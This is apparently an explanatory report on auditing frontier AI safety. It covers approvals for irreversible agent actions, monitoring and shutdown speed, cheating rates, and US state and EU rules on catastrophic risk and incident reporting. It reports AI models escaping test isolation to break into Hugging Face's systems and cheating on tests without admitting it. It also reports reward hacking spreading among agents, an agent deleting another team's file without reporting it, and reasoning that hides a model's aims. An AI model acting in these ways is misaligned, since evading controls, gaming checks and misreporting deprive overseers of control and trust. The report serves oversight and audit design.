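| None | All | 1 a day |
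| One approver who catches 99 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 every 100 days |
| One tired approver who catches 90 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 every 10 days |
| Two 99 percent approvers whose misses are unrelated | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 27 years |
| Two 99 percent approvers, where the second also misses half of what the first missed | 1 in 200 | 1 every 200 days |
| Two 99 percent approvers who miss the same cases | 1 in 100 | 1 every 100 days |

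Two approvers will tend to miss the same errors if both rely on the agent's description of its actions. For example, if the agent wrongly reports that a backup exists, both will approve a deletion. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute give reason to distrust such descriptions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one set of hacking tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

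Automated approvers that read a model's written reasoning have a related weakness, because that reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

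Reducing the number of irreversible actions is often better than adding approvers. If the company made 9,000 of the 10,000 actions recoverable, approvers who catch 99 percent of errors would let through one irreversible error every 1,000 days. The same 21 approvers would also have 10 minutes for each request instead of one.

The formula gives only an average, and errors may come in clusters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, that tested whether cheating spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. These agents were cheating to pass automated checks, which is much less serious than destroying data. But if irreversible errors spread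 in the same way, an average of one a day could mean months without any and then dozens in an afternoon. An approver who blocks a bad request would also need to keep other agents from seeing it.

### How fast a system can be stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, isolating risky work more strictly and extending its monitoring. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it monitors any use of tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

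OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

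In July, an alert within an hour would have been fast enough to matter. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after its models first got into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI used its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

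The invented company's agents take about 417,000 actions an hour, of which about 417 could be irreversible. If one fault affected all the agents, a pause after an hour would come too late for many of those actions and would be useless against a gas release. For harm that fast, the system has to block the action itself. The AI Security Institute took this approach after finding more cases of models hacking during its tests. It is restricting when agents can reach the internet and introducing real-time monitoring that should detect and block malicious ones, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

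Stopping an agent can also do damage. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, and one that controls a chemical reaction can't simply switch off. Developers need to decide in advance what state an agent should leave its work in when it stops, and auditors should time a practice shutdown instead of accepting the shutdown time stated in a policy.

### Why a low cheating rate is not enough

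The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the rate ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

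The cheating rate counts trivial and serious cases alike, whether the agent fooled an automated scorer or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent freeing up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. If that was the only copy, deleting it could matter more than a hundred faked scores.

Suppose one agent cheats in 62.8 percent of runs but can edit only a scratch copy, so each cheat wastes $10 of somebody's time. A thousand runs then cost $6,280. A second agent cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs, or eight times in a thousand, but can delete customer data. If one of those eight cheats destroys a database worth $1 million, the second agent does about 160 times as much damage as the first. These costs are invented and describe neither company's model, but the difference in damage here depends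 far more on what each agent can reach than on how often it cheats. CyberScoop similarly says of the UK tests that the problem could get worse even if cheating rates stay constant.

The rates also depend on the test. OpenAI found that running its model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold on the kind of test that led to the July incident. Anthropic warns that differences between models in its tests may partly reflect a failure to find the set-up most likely to make each one misbehave. Gray Swan's estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

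An auditor could reasonably take permissions away from an agent because it cheats at a high rate. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on such tasks is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A low rate is a much weaker reason to grant permissions, because at 10,000 irreversible actions a day, even a 0.8 percent rate means 80 cases of cheating a day.

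### What approvals cost

If an approver costs $60 an hour, each one-minute approval costs $1, and the invented company pays $10,000 a day for 10,000 of them. The approvals prevent 0.99 errors a day, so they pay for themselves if the average irreversible error costs more than about $10,100. If tired approvers catch only 90 percent of errors, the break-even figure rises to about $11,100. A manager who looked only at whether approvals were worth their cost would hardly notice that 10 times as many errors were getting through.

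Approving all 10 million actions would cost $10 million a day. If the reversible actions go wrong as often as the irreversible ones, this is worthwhile only if the average error costs at least about $10,100, and restoring an old version of a document costs far less. Approval makes sense for the actions near the bottom of the reversibility table and much less sense for the rest.

As with other rare catastrophes, past records may make approvals look wasteful. If 1 in 10,000 irreversible errors cost $1 billion and the rest cost $100 each, the average error would cost about $100,000, far above the break-even figure. But a company without approvals that made one irreversible error a day would have about a 69 percent chance of going 10 years without a $1 billion error.

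Monitoring costs less than having people approve everything, but OpenAI's monitoring still adds 20 percent to the running costs of the models it covers. That makes monitoring about a sixth of the combined total, which excludes work that OpenAI doesn't monitor. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates the burden when it describes the 20 percent as a severe tax on research and compares it to using a fifth of a computing cluster to police other models.

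The delays may have cost OpenAI more. It says the security work as a whole brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI's account of the incident lists no harm to its own customers' data, while Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to cause. A developer that counted only its own losses would probably spend too little on stopping its agents.

### Near misses as an early measure

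A near miss is a wrong action that a safeguard stopped or that happened to do no lasting harm. If the invented company's approvers catch 99 percent of wrong actions, they record 99 near misses for every irreversible error. After a month, an auditor would have about 30 near misses to study and probably no irreversible errors.

However, the number of blocked actions can fall because approvers are tired as well as because the agents have improved. Suppose approvers block 99 wrong actions in the first 100 days and 90 in the next 100. If the agents attempted 100 wrong actions in each period, the number of irreversible errors rose from 1 to 10. The company can check whether approvers are missing more by planting fake wrong requests and counting how many they stop. By the formula for clean tests, it would take about 300 planted requests without a miss to show that approvers miss fewer than 1 in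 100. Planting them also makes wrong requests less rare, which may help keep approvers alert.

Near misses differ in seriousness, so a log should record more than how many occurred. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, by how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. In 25 of these cases, the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection. An auditor could add a score for how reversible the action would have been. For near misses in testing, Anthropic would also ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use.

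The July incident is some evidence that near misses can give useful warning. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signs. But this is one case seen in hindsight, and measuring how well near misses predict disasters would also require counting the warnings that no disaster followed.

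Developers should limit how long a serious near miss can go without reaching someone who understands what it means and has the authority to stop the agents. A limit on the number of near misses would be a mistake, because a developer could meet it by looking less hard. OpenAI would have exceeded even a one-month limit. When its security team dealt with a related problem on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May, and the tests resumed.

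## What the law treats as catastrophic, and what an auditor could sign

When OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission in May 2026, the company probably had no duty to report it under California's new AI safety law. State laws on catastrophic AI risk measure that risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and they mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. They also let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, which limits what an auditor can conclude.

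### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Under California's SB 53, of which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an archive copy, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that one of the most advanced models will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

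- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same figures and list. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it was not specific enough. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

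The chatbot's weapons advice clearly belongs on the list. The gas release might not, however many people it killed, because an agent that opened the wrong valve by mistake during its assigned work did not evade anyone's control, and its mistake was not murder or assault.

The three laws also give no test for when several attacks count as a "single incident." Suppose a fault in one model leads agents to attack 20 companies on different days, and each attack destroys $60 million of property. The $1.2 billion total counts only if the 20 attacks are one incident. Financial auditors avoid this problem by adding up small errors.

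The laws do not count risk from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. This keeps the baseline for risk from drifting, as it does when each company compares its risk with its rivals' latest releases. California and Illinois also leave falls in share prices out of the $1 billion, although investors who rely on a financial audit might care mostly about those losses.

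### A size without a likelihood

Suppose one developer's model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills 60 people, and another's has a 1 in 100 million chance. Both harms are above the line. The words "foreseeable and material" presumably exclude some very remote risks, but the laws give no figure for how remote. They also don't distinguish between disasters above the line. At a 1 in a million chance per year, an attack that kills 60 people causes 0.00006 expected deaths a year, and one that kills 10 million causes 10.

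SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion determine which risks a developer has to assess and write about, but they don't prohibit the developer from taking those risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the law as "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency. California will review some of the law's definitions every year, including which models it covers, but not these thresholds.

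The European Union sets no casualty figure. Its AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from the most capable models. The Act defines this as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the Act. The code's drafters assumed, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

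Developers who sign the code write their own criteria for acceptable risk. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They apply the criteria with a safety margin and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. A risk estimate can be a percentage range or just a word such as "moderate".

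CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies set these criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance when they want to release a model. Doing so would have helped with Astra, because OpenAI wrote the model's security requirements and judged it against them within weeks. But the code allows developers to update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, so a company that sets its criteria in advance can still loosen them later.

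### What developers must report, and when

The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents" but set different deadlines. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out New York's timetable. The EU code has its own list of serious incidents.

| Law or code | Ordinary deadline | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours |
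| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred | 24 hours |
| EU code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline |

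In the three states, an incident is critical if a catastrophic risk materializes, or if people are hurt because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights or because the developer lost control of a model. It is also critical if, outside a test designed to provoke this, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Only the deception rule can apply before harm occurs.

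Anthropic's missing filters do not seem to qualify, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify only if the models' methods amounted to deception and the tests were not designed to provoke it. A developer would have five days to report a serious breach of that kind under the EU code.

Developers must also send the states confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU code requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Developers must update it sooner if something undermines their case that the risk is acceptable, and a near miss can be enough.

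### Seven uses of one word

Lawmakers use "material" for several different decisions.

| Phrase | Where | What it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | All three states | Whether a risk is serious enough to count |
| "Materially contribute" | All three states | How large a part the model must play in the harm |
| "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | All three states | When a model's deception becomes reportable |
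| "Material modification" of a framework | All three states | When a developer must publish the change and its reasons, within 30 days |
| "Materially false or misleading" | All three states | When a statement about safety breaks the law |
| "Material deviations" | Illinois | Which departures from the law an auditor must describe |
| "Materially undermined" | EU code | When a developer must update its case for acceptable risk |

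None of the four texts defines "material". In a financial audit, materiality always depends on the decisions of people who use the accounts. In these texts, the meaning changes with the phrase, so an auditor would need a separate threshold for each one. "Materially contribute", for example, is about causes. If a chatbot raises the number of successful attackers from 10 in 100 to 14 in 100, about 3 in 10 of the successes are due to the chatbot, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it contributed materially to any one of them.

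An auditor could sign any of three different conclusions about a developer: that it followed its own procedures, that its published safety statements are not materially false, or that its risk is acceptable.

### Whether the developer followed its procedures

All three states require large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's content requirements are slightly stricter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

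For an auditor who checks compliance, an error is a departure from the framework. The auditor can tolerate a report that comes out two days late, much as a financial auditor tolerates a few missing signatures, but not even one release of a model without a promised weapons test. The evidence is mostly records, interviews and system settings. If a step happens only a few times a year, such as approving a new model, the auditor can check every case.

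Sampling is riskier for steps that happen often. Suppose a developer granted 400 exemptions from its biological filter, and an auditor checks 59 at random and finds that the right person approved them all. At 95 percent confidence, as many as 18 of the 400 could still lack that approval, and one of those could cover 50,000 contractors. The auditor should check every exemption that covers many people and sample only the rest.

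A developer can also follow a weak framework perfectly. In August 2026 OpenAI's framework contained no Critical standard, so an auditor could not have checked Astra's safeguards against one. A company can also change a rule that it would otherwise break. The 30-day rule on material modifications lets outsiders see the change but not stop it. Under the European Commission's code, developers themselves assess, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

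### Whether its safety statements are true

Of the three conclusions, the one about published statements is most like an ordinary audit opinion. An error here is a difference between what the developer has published about its risks or safeguards and what the evidence supports. Leaving out an important fact can also be an error, because the states forbid misleading statements as well as false ones.

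The auditor has to decide whose decisions matter. Investors are too narrow a group, because a test based only on their decisions undercounts harm to outsiders. A better test is whether correcting the error could change what a regulator, a customer or a person exposed to the harm would reasonably do. Correcting a wrong release date would normally change nobody's decision, but correcting a claim that filters cover all traffic, when they miss a whole channel, could change many.

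Percentages can make an error look smaller than it is. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, and the auditor tries 1,000 and finds that it blocks 98.5 percent. The difference is only half a percentage point, but it means that 15 requests got through instead of the expected 10, which is 50 percent more. The auditor would need more tests to establish that the published figure is wrong, because a filter that really blocks 99 percent would let through at least 15 of 1,000 requests about 8 percent of the time.

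An auditor would support this conclusion by tracing each important claim to its data, repeating some of the tests and reading transcripts chosen at random. The EU code requires developers to give regulators at least five random samples from each relevant test, and more on request. Five samples can illustrate a test but are too few to check it, because if 1 in 100 results is wrong, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the five will be a wrong one.

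The legal ban on false statements is narrower than an auditor's idea of a misstatement, because it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, Anthropic later corrected its February rating of the risk from known biological weapons because of the missing filters. An auditor would have good grounds to call the original rating a material misstatement, because it assumed that a major safeguard was working. Under the law, Anthropic could easily argue good faith, but it would be harder to argue that publishing the rating was reasonable when nobody had checked every route to the models.

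### Whether the risk is acceptable

Here, an error is a residual risk above the limit. An auditor can't tolerate a small excess the way they could tolerate a slightly late report, because the limit already includes the tolerance.

None of the four texts sets a limit, so an auditor would have to use the developer's or set one independently. Under the EU code, for instance, an auditor could confirm that a model met the developer's criteria, but "acceptable" would then mean acceptable to the developer. Using that word would make a conclusion about procedures sound more reassuring than it is.

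Even if a government set a limit on the risk from biological weapons, nobody has good enough evidence about attackers to give reasonable assurance that the risk is below it.

A negative conclusion is easier to reach. An auditor can find that one safeguard is so weak that the risk exceeds any plausible limit, or, as METR did in May, that the developer's evidence doesn't support its rating. Neither finding requires a precise estimate of the risk.

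### How much work stands behind the signature

Two auditors can sign the same statement after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. They range from level 1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to level 4, continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

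A higher level of assurance would make conclusions about procedures and statements more reliable. An auditor who looked at Anthropic's systems for two weeks might never have come across the contractor platforms, whereas one with continuous access would have had 11 months to notice them. But no level of assurance provides a missing risk limit, so even the most thorough audit of a company with a weak framework would establish only that the company follows it.

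Internal auditors could do some of the continuous work. Gomez and co-authors made a proposal for internal audit in December 2025, and the European Commission's code suggests that a head of internal audit or a board committee could check how a company manages risk. Internal auditors know the systems and are there all year, but they depend on the company for their jobs, so an outside auditor would have to test their work before relying on it.

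A developer's redactions also limit what readers can judge. Anthropic instructs external reviewers of its risk reports to judge whether its redactions are "material" to their disagreements with the company. Suppose a reviewer objects that a survey of 16 employees was too small. Redacting the number 16 would be material, because readers could not see why the reviewer objected, but redacting the name of the survey software would not.

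This test is useful but narrow. If the reviewer and the company agree that a particular trick defeats a safeguard, a redaction that hides this fact is not material to any disagreement, though readers might care about it more than anything else in the report. State law is weaker still, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind. Developers may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

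### What Illinois will require

Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer would have no power to veto an Illinois audit, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August report.

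The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with one section of the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. That section requires the developer to follow its safety framework, so the law clearly requires a conclusion about procedures. It also bans materially false statements, so the auditor has to consider those too.

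The law does not require an auditor to conclude whether the risk is acceptable, but the question could still come up indirectly. If a developer publishes a claim that its catastrophic risk is very low, the auditor has to consider whether the claim is false or misleading. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor would mainly examine the developer's grounds for the claim, not whether the risk is very low. A developer could make this difficult by publishing only vague claims.

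"Substantially" has no definition either. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing, where the standards set no threshold for AI safety. Counting the requirements a developer met can't settle the question, because some matter more than others. Suppose a developer met 198 out of 200. If the two failures were an incomplete list of the languages a model supports and a typing error in a web address, it complied substantially. If one of them was a skipped weapons test, meeting 99 percent of the requirements would not show substantial compliance.

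The audit does not cover the duty to report critical incidents, which is in a different section. An auditor will check whether the company follows its framework's process for identifying and responding to incidents, but doesn't have to check that it reported them to the state within 72 hours. Oddly, Illinois is stricter about substitutes for its own law, since a developer may comply with a designated federal law instead only if that law requires independent audits of both incident reporting and risk assessments.

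The assessment of internal controls may be the most valuable part of the audit. An auditor could report a lapse like Anthropic's as a serious weakness in the company's controls even if it fell outside the incident rules and broke no specific promise in a framework. The first audits may have little to examine, because Illinois's requirements to have a framework and to have it audited take effect on the same day, although developers should already have frameworks under the other states' laws.

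The penalties are modest, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the developer may worry more about the published audit report.

### Whether to disclose every failure

Incident rules mostly start with harm, and auditors have to decide what is material without a definition. One response is to drop the threshold and have developers disclose every failure, however small, of a safeguard against catastrophic risk.

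The best reason for this is that the size of a failure is a poor guide to the size of its cause. Suppose a developer finds that a filter was off for five employees for 10 minutes. If the cause was a setting that also applies to 50,000 contractors, the small failure is the first sign of a large one, and anyone who dismissed it as immaterial would have missed the warning. The unauthorised internet use that OpenAI's staff saw in May was a similar sign.

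A rule without a threshold also stops developers from deciding for themselves which failures matter, when they have a reason to decide that few do. A regulator who received reports from every company could notice that the same trick was defeating several filters, which no single company could see. The European Commission's code gives a practical reason to at least keep full records: the information that explains a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time anyone looks for it.

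The objection is that readers would get too much detail to find what matters. If a filter receives a million dangerous requests a year and misses 1 in 100, the developer would have to disclose 10,000 failures. Ten such developers would disclose 100,000. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 14 people. If five of the entries revealed that a filter was off for a whole channel, the readers would have to find them among 99,995 others, which would make it easy for a company to hide a bad failure. Publishing details of a trick that still works would also help attackers, and a company that has to disclose every failure it finds may stop looking for them.

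Much of this depends on what counts as a failure. A filter that misses 1 in 100 requests is working as its developer expected, and one published miss rate covers all 10,000 misses. The filter fails as a safeguard when someone turns it off, when it never ran on a channel, or when people find a method that repeatedly gets past it. A developer might have a few dozen such failures a year, few enough for readers to handle.

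Disclosure could also happen in stages. The auditor and the regulator could see the full list immediately, and the public could see each entry once the developer had fixed the problem. The EU code offers a model for the delay, because it normally bars developers from holding up outside testers' findings for more than 30 business days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a system, though it notes that these can be related to the incidents it covers. A list of safeguard failures would have to include both kinds, because people lose a filter's protection whether an attacker defeats it or an employee turns it off.

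Grouping failures returns some discretion to the developer, who could describe five separate holes in a filter as one. An auditor can check for this by drawing a random sample of individual misses from the raw logs and tracing each one to an entry on the list or to the published miss rate. It is more difficult to prevent the developer from searching less thoroughly for failures. The auditor would have to run its own tests and compare the results with what the developer disclosed.
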